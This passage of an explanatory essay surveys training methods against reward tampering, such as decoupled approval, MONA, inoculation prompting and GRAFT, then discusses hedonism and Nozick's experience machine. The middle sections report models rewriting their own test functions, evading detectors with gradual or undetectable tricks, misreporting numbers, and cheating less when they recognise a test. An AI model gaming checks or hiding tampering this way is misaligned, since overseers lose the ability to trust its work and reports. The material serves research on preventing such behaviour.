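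The remedy is to reward the robot for serving people who *would have had* a wristband if it had checked everyone's identification. Half the visitors are adults, and two-thirds of visitors look their age. A young-looking visitor is therefore an adult with probability 1/3, and the average reward for serving them is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. Giving them a wristband doesn't change this, so the robot has no reason to do it. But checking identification still lowers the robot's reward, so it judges by appearance instead, and a third of the people it serves are under age.

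Everitt and colleagues call the goal in designs like this a *counterfactual reward function*. It is the reward function that people would have given the agent if it had followed a fixed safe policy. For each way the world might be, the agent works out

*P*(*R* | world) = Σ *P*(*h* | safe policy, world) × *P*(*R* | *h*),

summed over every possible history *h* of actions and observations. The first factor is the probability of that history under the safe policy, and the second is the probability that the history would lead people to choose reward function *R*. The agent then pursues the result by whatever actions work best in the real world. The safe policy doesn't have to be a good way to do the task, as long as it leads to honest feedback.

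Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a grid in which an agent could ask a parent about its career before collecting money or a stethoscope. The money was worth 10 to a banker, and the stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The mother's answer counted as correct because the safe policy was to go to her.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner | True reward | Counterfactual learner | True reward |
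|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Goes straight to the money | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids asking and takes the money | −0.1 | Goes straight to the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |

In the first two rows, both agents know beforehand what the parents would say. The ordinary learner's goal changes only when it hears an answer, so it asks a pointless question in one case and refuses to ask in the other. The counterfactual learner can use what it already knows.

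This approach avoids one difficulty of direct learning, because the agent can learn from experience how people respond to what it does. But its predictions will be reliable only if people would respond the same way in the imagined situation. Predicting the responses may also take a lot of computation. The designers still have to define the safe policy in terms the agent can apply, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

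The agent may also ignore a real correction if people wouldn't have made it under the safe policy. If someone notices a flaw only because of something the agent did, the user imagined under the safe policy wouldn't have noticed it, so the agent has no reason to change its goal. Armstrong and O'Rourke say this method is therefore unsuitable when people want actual control over an agent.

To do this, they propose counting drinks only when a person has checked the visitor's identification. This keeps real human judgements in the reward. If the robot can't predict or influence who is checked, it has to serve every visitor as if the drink might count, and the scheme works only under that condition.

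A learning process that people can correct is hard to protect from manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to get much of it right in advance.

Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns by one of these methods but plans as if the learning process will never change. It can then prepare for what it may learn about people's goals, but has no reason to stop people from replacing the process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can switch to a process that always returns the current reward function, which turns the agent into an ordinary TI-ignoring one. But that reward function may already contain the agent's mistakes.

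## Which training methods reduce tampering in practice?

Researchers began testing some of these ideas on neural networks in 2020, in a simulated world where an agent could physically disturb its own reward. Researchers have since tried other methods on language models. Some of these methods remove the gain from tampering. Others leave the gain in place but make it harder to collect, or are meant to keep a tampering habit from lasting.

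### Reward made of blocks

Most simulators send reward to the agent through a channel it can't touch, which makes tampering impossible. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removes that channel from a three-dimensional game. Reward passes through a "register", a pair of blocks that lie in the same rooms as the agent. A program moves one block so that the distance between the two represents the reward, and the agent reads the reward from that distance. If the agent pushes the block that the program moves, it falsifies the next reading, and if it pushes the other block, it falsifies every reading from then on.

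In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple worth 10 is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. An ordinary reward learner ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them to new positions.

### Asking about a different action

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used this game to test whether an agent could learn from feedback it was able to corrupt. At each step, their agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor for an approval score on the other, and learns only from that score. The score already accounts for long-term consequences, so the agent only tries to choose the action with the highest approval at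 each step.

Suppose the agent can either work, which the supervisor scores 1, or push the blocks, which the supervisor scores 0. Pushing adds 10 to whatever score the agent then reads. If the agent asks about the action it takes, working shows 1 and pushing shows 10, so it learns to push. If it asks about a separately drawn action, and pushes half the time, it reads these scores:

| | When it works | When it pushes | Average |
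|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about working | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Asks about pushing | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Working keeps its true lead of 1 point no matter how often the agent pushes, because pushing raises the score for both questions equally.

The proof for a neural network uses the same reasoning. The network's update is proportional to (*δ*(*k*) + *c*) × ∇log *π*(*k*), where *k* is the action the agent asks about, *δ*(*k*) is the supervisor's true score, *c* is the corruption, and ∇log *π*(*k*) is the direction of change that makes *k* more likely. Since *k* is independent of the action taken, the corrupted part of the update averages to E[*c*] × E[∇log *π*(*k*)]. The second factor is zero because the actions' probabilities always add up to 1.

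This works only if the corruption adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. If pushing the blocks instead raised only the score for pushing, from 0 to 10, the score would average 5 when the agent asked about pushing and 1 when it asked about working. An agent would have this effect if it persuaded its supervisor to approve of manipulation. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption break their assumption.

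| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent couldn't disturb | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so 6 per cent is roughly the rate of accidental disturbance. A second version of decoupled approval, based on Q-learning, did worse, tampering in 12 per cent of episodes.

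Most of the improvement came from replacing reward with approval and having the agent look only one step ahead. Without decoupling, the approval agent didn't seek out chances to tamper, but when its route for collecting apples happened to pass a register, it grabbed the blocks. The supervisor was also unusually good because it was a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge long-term consequences without that advantage.

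The penalty failed even though its detector had looked reliable. When Uesato and colleagues tested the detector on an ordinary agent trained without it, it stopped 98 per cent of episodes. An agent trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

### Looking only one step ahead

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applied the one-step idea to language models. An ordinary agent maximises present and future reward together, so training can reinforce an early action because it made a later trick possible. MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") trains the agent to maximise only *r*ₜ + *A*ₜ, where *r*ₜ is the reward for the current step and *A*ₜ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or another model, but must not base the forecast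 on what happens afterwards.

In a causal influence diagram of MONA, no path runs from the agent's action through later states to the quantity it maximises, so the agent gains nothing by setting up a future reward hack unless the overseer approves of the first step.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings:

- **Writing tests.** Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests, however simple, and then for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests and poor code. It earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on tests it hadn't written.
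- **Judging loans.** The same model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decide from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary model learned to describe English applicants more doubtfully than identical Welsh ones and to decide by the tone. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.
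- **Blocking a camera.** In a small grid, an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw this happen. The ordinary agent blocked the camera with a box so that it could score with both boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

The two language-model comparisons used the same rewards for both methods, so the difference in results came from how many earlier actions training credited for each reward. In the camera task, tampering returned when the researchers let the agent optimise over more steps.

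An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good plan if the overseer fails to see its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. MONA also works less well when forecasts are poor. In the camera task, an agent with a noisier forecast had to look further ahead to do the job at all, although some settings still gave good performance without tampering.

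In January 2025, MONA's developers thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time. That judgement predates the July 2026 incident, in which hundreds of agents made elaborate preparations to deceive a scorer. MONA is designed to discourage such preparations, but nobody has shown that it would have prevented these.

MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step. The coding model could still write a program that listed the expected answers, and any model could mislead the overseer about its current action. Decoupled approval addresses part of this problem. Developers can also undo MONA's benefit by accident. When the researchers based approval on how a frozen copy of the model completed the loan task, the model learned to pass the nationality to the copy through the tone of its summary.

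### Repairs to language models

Denison and colleagues found that models trained on minor gaming sometimes rewrote their reward code. Training the models not to game the early tasks reduced the later tampering but did not eliminate it. Anthropic had a similar result in 2025 with models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. According to The Decoder, further training on human feedback made one model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when programming.

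Taking the score out of the model's control had a more direct effect. In Africa and Ting's self-grading experiment, this removed the reward for inflated grades, although the models still overrated their summaries.

Developers can also remove the incentive to tamper by closing loopholes in the training environment, but someone has to find each loophole first. *Steering RL Training* describes a set of programming problems in which Qwen3-4B, a small language model, could overwrite the function that tested its code. The model learned to do this in every run, within about 100 training steps, and eventually did it 79 per cent of the time.

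Even large developers struggle to find every loophole. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests, and attributes them partly to the models' willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage such behaviour, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

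### Permission to cheat

With *inoculation prompting*, developers leave the loophole open but tell the model during training that exploiting the environment is allowed. They remove this permission afterwards. mbgsec's *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes Anthropic's results, in which the method significantly reduced wider misbehaviour on every evaluation. The method could also reduce cheating after training.

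The proposed explanation is that models learn from human text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, so rewarding forbidden cheating strengthens both. If the cheating is permitted, rewarding it need not make the model worse in other ways. Strict instructions not to cheat made models more likely to lie and sabotage.

A related method has the model answer a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains it on that answer as if the prompt had permitted misbehaviour. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming without Modifying the Specification* reports that this stopped models from learning to overwrite the functions that evaluated them.

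Changing the prompt may also hide a problem instead of solving it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common repairs can leave a model that behaves well until something in its context triggers the old behaviour. A model that cheated only when it had permission might cheat again when a user's request resembled the training prompt.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* tests a method meant to keep the model's understanding of the task from drifting. The method penalises changes in how the model predicts the words of the prompt, but leaves its answers free to change. On three tasks, it kept cheating below 3 per cent, compared with up to 100 per cent under standard training.

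### Confining what the model learns from cheating

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, Anthropic's alignment blog, October 2026) describes another method, called GRAFT, which adds two sets of artificial neurons to a model. When a monitor flags an attempt as cheating, training updates only one set, which developers delete after training. The monitor never changes the reward, so the model doesn't get more reward by evading the monitor.

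In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this on an arithmetic game with Qwen3-8B. The model submitted a solution and a function that tested it, and earned reward if the solution passed, so rewriting the test was reward-function tampering. The only tampering the monitor could recognise was substituting a test that always passed.

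With no repair, the model used that trick in most attempts. A penalty stopped the trick, but the model then learned to delete one of the game's rules from the test, which it did in about 26 per cent of attempts. A developer relying on the monitor would have thought the model was honest. Inoculation prompting reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

With GRAFT, the model cheated in up to 38 per cent of attempts during training and in almost none after the researchers deleted the extra neurons. Its success rate on a version of the game where cheating was impossible was also about 16 percentage points higher than the original model's. When the researchers let every attempt update both sets of neurons and then deleted one set, the model still cheated about 22 per cent of the time, so confining the updates was necessary.

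This experiment is weaker evidence about cheating that a monitor misses. The model never adopted the undetectable tricks during training, perhaps because the detectable one already earned full reward. In tests on a much smaller model, undetectable cheating did appear, and GRAFT reduced it more than any other method. But some of the training in those tests also penalised detected cheating, and GRAFT often led to worse performance on the task itself than penalties did.

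The largest test used Qwen3-32B, which learned from recorded attempts at programming tasks instead of from rewards. Half of the attempts involved cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. When prompted to cheat, the original model did so about 30 per cent of the time, and the finished model never did. Without that prompt, most of the methods produced little cheating, so the test could not distinguish them clearly. It also included only one training run per method.

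### Does tampering still pay?

A training method removes the incentive to tamper if tampering no longer earns extra reward. The methods with the strongest theoretical case for achieving this have been tested at the smallest scale.

| Method | Does tampering still earn reward in training? | Largest system tested |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | No, if corruption raises all scores equally | A game-playing network |
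| MONA | Only through single-step tricks | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| Separating self-grades from reward | Not through the grade | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Correcting the environment | Only through loopholes nobody has found | Claude models |
| Penalising detected tampering | Yes, if the detector misses it | Qwen3-8B |
| Inoculation prompting | Yes | Claude models |
| GRAFT | Yes | Qwen3-32B |

Penalties only make tampering harder, since the model has to avoid detection. Inoculation prompting and GRAFT try to limit what the model carries into later use, without making tampering harder during training. They could still be the better choice when a detector is unreliable, because a penalty then teaches the model to hide its tampering. Removing the incentive isn't a complete solution either. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model might still carry out multi-step tricks that MONA never rewarded, because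 of a character it acquired elsewhere. Developers can add monitoring to any of these methods to catch some of the remaining tampering.

### Evidence from the newest models

Intelligibberish's *Tell Your AI Cheating Is OK* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses inoculation prompting when training its production Claude models. Claude's cheating rate on Gray Swan's tests fell between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. But the tests measure finished models, whose training differed in many ways, so they don't show whether any one method caused the fall.

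The fall may also be partly because models have become better at recognising tests. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude models tasks designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5. In one task where Fable 5.2 did cheat, telling it in one sentence that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced its cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. The same sentence reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent.

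Some of Fable 5.2's cheating was also easy to miss. At first, peralice thought the automatic grader had wrongly flagged honest runs, then found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. The experiments were quick, and peralice calls the results very tentative. On ordinary tasks with weak graders, Fable 5.2 seemed to lie and exploit flaws about as often as Opus 5.5, so its training may have made it better at avoiding obvious traps without making it much more honest.

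## Is a life of pleasant experiences enough for a good life?

Even a perfect training method could only make an agent pursue the aim its designers chose. If they chose people's pleasure, the agent would do people good only if pleasure is what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers call this kind of good *well-being*, and hedonism is one of the oldest theories of it.

### What hedonism claims

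Crisp's *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality* defines hedonism as the view that pleasure is the only thing that is good for any being, and that only its pleasantness makes it good. On this view, pain is likewise the only thing that is bad for anyone. These are claims about what is good or bad in itself, so hedonists agree that money, friends and knowledge can improve a life, but only by bringing pleasure or preventing pain. Their view doesn't imply that people always seek pleasure, or that seeking it is morally right.

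*The Elements of Well-Being* gives the example of an amateur sleuth who spends the last five years of her life trying to find out how a child disappeared. She dies mistakenly believing that she has solved the case. According to hedonism, the failure itself did not harm her, because her life felt exactly as it would have if she had succeeded.

Hedonists disagree about what pleasure is. It might be a distinctive feeling, like the taste of chocolate or nausea. Heathwood (2014) objects in *Faring Well and Getting What You Want* that a creature could be indifferent to this feeling, or even find it unbearable, and it is hard to believe that the feeling would then be good for the creature. Pleasure might instead be an attitude towards something, such as a taste, a piece of music or the news of a pay rise. Heathwood thinks this attitude involves desire, so that enjoying a taste means wanting to have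 that taste while one is having it. *The Elements of Well-Being* combines the two ideas by defining pleasures as experiences that people find attractive solely because of how they feel.

The main attraction of hedonism is the thought that nothing can benefit or harm a person without affecting their experience. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, reports that many people feel something doesn't "touch" a person in the right way if it leaves their experience unchanged, and thinks it is a fairly small step from there to hedonism. That step still needs an argument, since experiences other than pleasure might matter too. But hedonists start from pleasure, which almost everyone accepts as a good, and they can explain why many other things, such as friendship and success, seem good, because these usually bring pleasure.

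### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asks the reader to imagine a machine that can produce any experience by stimulating the brain. A person plugged into it would float in a tank, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would have to stay outside to look after others. Nozick asks whether the reader would plug in for life.

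Nozick expected readers to refuse, and gave three reasons:

- People want to do certain things, and not just have the experience of doing them.
- They want to be a certain kind of person. Someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind, so plugging in is "a kind of suicide".
- The machine confines people to a reality that other people have made, and cuts them off from anything deeper.

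Nozick then imagined machines that would make up for these losses. A transformation machine would turn people into whatever sort of person they wanted to be, but Nozick thought they still wouldn't plug into the experience machine afterward. A result machine would bring about in the real world whatever its user would have achieved. Nozick was most disturbed that all these machines would live people's lives for them.

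A second version of the argument, from 1989, involves no technology. A man is proud of his art, his marriage and his children, but he never finds out that the critics only pretend to admire his work, his wife has secret affairs, and his children detest him. Few parents would want such a life for a child, however happy it felt. Nozick's explanation is that the man wants his family to love him, not just to enjoy thinking that they do.

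### From refusing to plug in to rejecting hedonism

These cases suggest that most people value reality as well as pleasure, but it doesn't follow that reality is good for them and hedonism is false. Most people also value wealth, and that doesn't make it good in itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* recommends a more cautious argument, that the best explanation of why reality matters to so many people is that it really is good for them. This argument would fail if there were a better explanation.

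Bramble thinks Nozick never meant to rely on what people would choose. On this reading the argument has two premises:

1. Plugging in would not be best for a person.
2. If hedonism were true, plugging in would be best for a person.

Hedonism is therefore false. Asking readers whether they would plug in is just meant to help them see that the first premise is true. Nozick similarly says in the 1989 version that contact with reality is important whether or not people want it, and that people want it because it is important.

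This version avoids some objections. Someone might refuse to plug in because the machine could break down or fall into the hands of fanatics, which is a good reason even for a hedonist. Bramble replies that we can ask whether life in a machine that never fails would be best for someone, and that most people still say no. But the same irrelevant factors that make people refuse to plug in may also influence this answer. A person who finds the tank disgusting, or thinks it selfish to abandon others, may judge the life inside it to be worse than it is.

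The second premise is also open to challenge. The machine has to make people forget that they chose it, and some philosophers think this could replace one mind with another. If it did, the original person would not be there to feel any pleasure. Bramble answers that someone could be connected while asleep, with no memories to remove, and that this would still not seem best for them.

Fred Feldman, a hedonist who treats pleasure as an attitude, has proposed that pleasure counts for more when its object is true. Pleasure in a marriage that exists only in the machine would then add less to a life than pleasure in a real marriage. This gives the answer most people want, but by Crisp's definition it isn't hedonism, because something other than pleasantness affects how good a pleasure is.

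### What people say when asked

For decades philosophers mostly assumed that people would refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put the original scenario to 79 first-year students in New Zealand, and about 84 per cent refused. But about a third of those who refused gave reasons the scenario rules out, such as the risk of a malfunction, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A 2018 study by Guido Löhr found that 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality, and 39 per cent of other people who did, made this or a similar mistake in imagining the scenario.

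In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He asked students to imagine a stranger telling them that their whole life so far had taken place inside a machine, and asking whether they wanted to leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent chose to leave when told nothing about their real life, 13 per cent when told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and 50 per cent when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

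De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they know, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call an irrational preference for keeping things as they are *status quo bias*. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes an experiment in which students were randomly given a mug or a chocolate bar and could freely swap it for the other. Only about 10 per cent swapped, far fewer than would be expected if they had simply chosen the one they liked better. People generally weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain, and plugging in means losing one's whole present life.

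Each of De Brigard's groups had only 24 students, so a result of 50 per cent is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 30 to 70. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 13 per cent as the share who choose reality when the question is reversed, but that figure comes from the version in which the participant's real life is in a prison. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, also points out that reversing the question makes the machine the familiar option, so the bias remains but now favours staying in.

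Weijers tried to design a case in which neither option was the familiar one. A stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He now has to choose one for good. About 55 per cent of students said the machine would be best for him.

That is about 40 percentage points more than chose the machine in Nozick's version. The slides *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) break the increase into three steps. Removing distractions from the story accounted for 16 points, asking about a stranger for 12, and giving the stranger a life divided between the machine and reality for the last 12. So status quo bias seems to be only part of the explanation.

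Another part is the people one would leave behind. In 2018 Weijers asked 140 Americans about a machine that would give them enhanced versions of everyone they loved, but no contact with the real people. This time 42 per cent said they should accept. In a second survey, Weijers asked 101 people to suppose that their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and 68 per cent said they should accept.

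Weijers takes this to show that reality isn't worth much without one's family. The result is also awkward for hedonism, because the machine offered the same delightful imitations in both surveys, and a person who cared only about experience would have had little reason to answer them differently. Many people apparently wanted the company of their actual friends and relatives.

| Survey | Situation | Chose the machine |
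|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2013) | Nozick's original | 16% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Already inside, real life not described | 46% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Already inside, really in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Already inside, really rich in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers (2013) | Boris, happier in the machine | 55% |
| Weijers (2018) | Family and friends stay in reality | 42% |
| Weijers (2018) | Family and friends already in machines | 68% |

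Other studies confirm that the answers depend heavily on the wording. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29 per cent of people would accept a machine but 53 per cent would accept a pill, though the pill changed only how people felt and left them in the real world. In a study at a Chinese university, Kimberly Inglis described a future in which every sentient being receives constant, heroin-like pleasure without a simulated world. Only 5.3 per cent of respondents thought this a good future to aim for. This scenario is closer to wireheading than Nozick's machine, though respondents may have been reacting to imposing it on everyone.

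These surveys undermine the claim that nearly everyone rejects the machine once they understand it, but they give hedonism little support. In the Boris story, life in the machine is vastly more enjoyable, so a hedonist should find the choice easy, yet 45 per cent chose reality. Those who chose the machine needn't be hedonists either. As Rowland notes, they may think that reality is good for people but that a great deal of pleasure is worth more. De Brigard's students chose reality far more often when it meant wealth than when it meant prison, as one would expect of people who care about both reality and pleasure.

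### Comparing two lives

One can test whether reality matters at all by comparing two equally pleasant lives that differ only in how real they are. Crisp asks readers to compare a rich life that includes writing a great novel with a life in a machine that feels exactly the same. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) describes a similar comparison by the philosopher Eden Lin, in which nobody cares about or depends on the person in the machine, so letting others down can't make that life worse. Neither comparison requires anyone to leave a familiar life or trust a machine. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for the people who live them, but most readers feel that the real one is better.

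Rowland tested this by rewriting the Boris story so that Boris would be equally happy in the machine or in reality. Of 81 people, 73 said that he should choose reality. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The survey didn't let people answer that the lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a serious mistake. Rowland replies that people also had to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. That reply is reasonable, but what critics call the *freebie problem* is more difficult. Even someone who is 99 per cent sure that hedonism is true should tell Boris to choose reality, because he loses no pleasure by choosing it and there is a 1 per cent chance that it is good for him. When choosing reality involves no loss of pleasure, a survey can't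 distinguish people who value it highly from people who merely suspect that it might have some value.

The problem affects choices more than judgements. Lin asks which life is better for the person, and a convinced hedonist should answer that neither is better, even if they would choose one of them to be safe. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer raise another objection, that the real life seems better because it does more for the world. This may explain some of the reaction to Crisp's novelist, but it explains less convincingly why the deceived husband seems unfortunate, since he does as much for the world as he would if his wife loved him.

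### Can hedonists explain the intuition away?

Hedonists can admit that the real life seems better but argue that we shouldn't rely on how it seems. Crisp suggests that evolution produced this impression. Early humans who valued honesty were harder to deceive, and those who valued achievement for its own sake became better hunters and won food and status. People would then feel that authenticity and achievement are good for them even if only pleasure is good for them.

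Matthew Silverstein argues that people learn what to desire from what makes them happy. Wanting to stay in touch with reality usually makes people happier, so that desire grows stronger, while wanting happiness itself tends to make them less happy, so that desire weakens. If people's judgements about well-being follow their desires, they will end up undervaluing the happiness that shaped those desires.

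Bramble asks which judgements about well-being would survive this treatment. Evolution presumably also gave people the judgement that pleasure is good, so the hedonist needs a reason to trust that judgement and reject the others. Silverstein seems to think the desire for happiness is a special case, but Bramble finds the argument for this underdeveloped. Bramble also finds it obvious that plugging in would not be best, but doubts that he desires contact with reality for its own sake. If he is right about his desires, his judgement can't simply reflect a desire for such contact.

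Rawlette (2010) argues that hedonism itself may justify treating other things as valuable in themselves, because people who do so generally get more pleasure. If so, a hedonist should expect good people to recoil from the machine. This is probably the best of the replies, because it doesn't assume that people are making a mistake in how they live. But it shows only that the intuition is compatible with hedonism, and gives no reason to believe hedonism.

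### The paradox of hedonism

Silverstein and Rawlette both rely on the old observation that people who aim only at pleasure tend not to get it. Joseph Butler described this *paradox of hedonism* in 1726. John Stuart Mill, himself a hedonist, wrote after a period of depression, "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so."

The usual explanation of the paradox of hedonism is that people are bad at predicting what will please them, or that checking one's mood spoils it. Dietz (2021), in *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, develops a deeper explanation from Butler. If pleasure comes from getting what one wants, a person must first want something other than pleasure. Someone who enjoys hiking, for example, wants to be on the hill. Someone who wanted only pleasure would have no interest in hills, films or food, and so would have nothing to enjoy. Caring about other people's pleasure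 helps only a little, because if everyone wanted only pleasure, their own or other people's, none of them would have anything to take pleasure in.

None of this directly contradicts hedonism, since pleasure could be the only good and still be hard to get by aiming at it. Dietz therefore adds two assumptions. The first is that rational people don't want something for its own sake if they believe it has no value in itself. A rational person who thought only pleasure had such value would then want nothing else for its own sake, and would get little pleasure. The second is that, other things being equal, we should reject a theory of value if believing it would prevent rational people from getting what is good according to the theory.

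The second assumption is easier to doubt. A true belief can be bad for the person who holds it, and a hedonist might be better off forgetting about hedonism for most of the day. Dietz also concedes that the argument works only against people who think only well-being has value. He adds that similar arguments threaten some rival theories and that sophisticated versions of hedonism may escape it.

The paradox of hedonism wouldn't stop Nozick's machine from giving pleasure, because a person inside it still wants to finish the novel or win the friend, and enjoys seeming to succeed. The paradox may be a bigger problem for someone with an electrode and no other interests. If pleasure is just a feeling, electric current could produce it in a person who wants nothing, but not if Butler is right that pleasure comes from satisfying desires for other things.

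### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues have found that the brain handles *wanting* and *liking* through overlapping but separable systems. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* summarises the evidence. Researchers measure wanting by how hard an animal will work for something, and liking partly by its facial reactions. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at very salty ones, and these reactions change with the animal's needs, much as human enjoyment does. For example, a rat short of salt licks its lips at a concentration that would normally make it gape.

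Dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, accounts for much of the difference. Mice with raised dopamine work harder for sweet food and are less easily distracted, but they show no more sign of enjoying it. The more a drug raises people's dopamine, the more of it they report wanting, but they don't report liking it more. Patients with Parkinson's disease have lost many of the brain cells that produce dopamine, yet chocolate milk tastes as good to them as to people without the disease.

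This means Olds's rats may not have been overcome by bliss, as is usually assumed. Their lever presses and the shocks they put up with both measure wanting. A current that acted mainly on the wanting system would make a rat crave it and press just as tirelessly, with little pleasure. A hedonist therefore has no reason to envy an animal just because it can't stop pressing.

*Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* draws a different conclusion, that people want more than pleasure and so an AI that maximised pleasure would not give them what they want. That may be true, but it refutes only the psychological claim that all desire is for pleasure. Hedonists about well-being can even use the evidence. If people can want things without liking them, their choices are a poor guide to what they will enjoy, and a refusal to enter the machine may reflect the wanting system more than what would be good for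 them. Those who think that pleasure isn't everything can reply that they were judging the two lives, not just reporting a craving.

### Is a machine's reward pleasure?

An agent with a high reward is not necessarily enjoying itself. In a brain, a signal can drive an animal towards something, or help it learn, without adding to its pleasure. Reward in reinforcement learning also drives behaviour and learning, but Everitt and Hutter's definition of a reward maximiser does not involve feelings.

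Reward also doesn't behave like a measure of pleasure. Suppose an agent works for exactly 100 steps and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, the total for every plan falls by 100, so the agent ranks its plans and acts as before. But no reward is now above zero. If positive rewards were pleasures and negative ones pains, the subtraction would have turned a pleasant existence into a painful one without changing anything the agent did.

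Whether a machine's reward could be pleasure depends on what pleasure is. If pleasure is a feeling, the machine must have experiences, and a rising number isn't evidence that it does. If pleasure is an attitude, the machine must have that attitude towards its reward. Heathwood distinguishes wanting something in the sense of voluntarily going for it from being genuinely attracted to it, and thinks that only satisfying the second kind of want makes anyone better off. A reward maximiser clearly has the first kind, which is why reward might seem a better candidate for pleasure on this view, but the machine's behaviour alone doesn't show that it has the second.

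A machine might feel pleasure, but a high reward is no reason to think it does. An agent that seized control of its reward would succeed by its own standard, but a hedonist could still consider the outcome worthless because the agent might feel no pleasure.

### Which agents would plug in?

Everitt and Hutter compare Nozick's question with the choice between two agent designs. They imagine a machine that offers the most pleasant delusions but leaves whoever enters it useless to the real world. A reward maximiser would enter, because the delusions include maximum reward. An agent whose utility function scores the state of the world would stay out, because the machine could make it seem to be winning at chess, for example, without it actually winning.

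The comparison shows which agents would plug in, but not whether they would be right to. It also depends on the agent's goal. A person's feelings are part of the world too, so an agent whose utility function counted only its own felt pleasure would enter the machine without being deceived.

Nozick's result machine would produce in the world whatever its user would have achieved. An agent whose only goal was a won position on the board would therefore use it. Nozick thought that people still would not, because they want to play the game themselves, which would be a further difference between them and both designs.

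## What would a machine do if told to maximise happiness?

An agent whose goal is human happiness might put people into an experience machine even if it would not enter one itself. It can pursue that goal by changing people without tampering with its own reward process, so safeguards on its sensors and reward function would not prevent this kind of wireheading.

### Learning happiness from faces and voices

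Before his work on model-based utility, Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, suggested making machines want people to be happy. He doubted that rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics would control them, because rules are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine might search them for loopholes like a lawyer. His plan had three steps:

1. Fairly simple machines learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
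2. Engineers build the result into a more intelligent machine as the source of its reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are not.
3. The machine learns to predict people's future happiness, and its predictions also count towards its reward.

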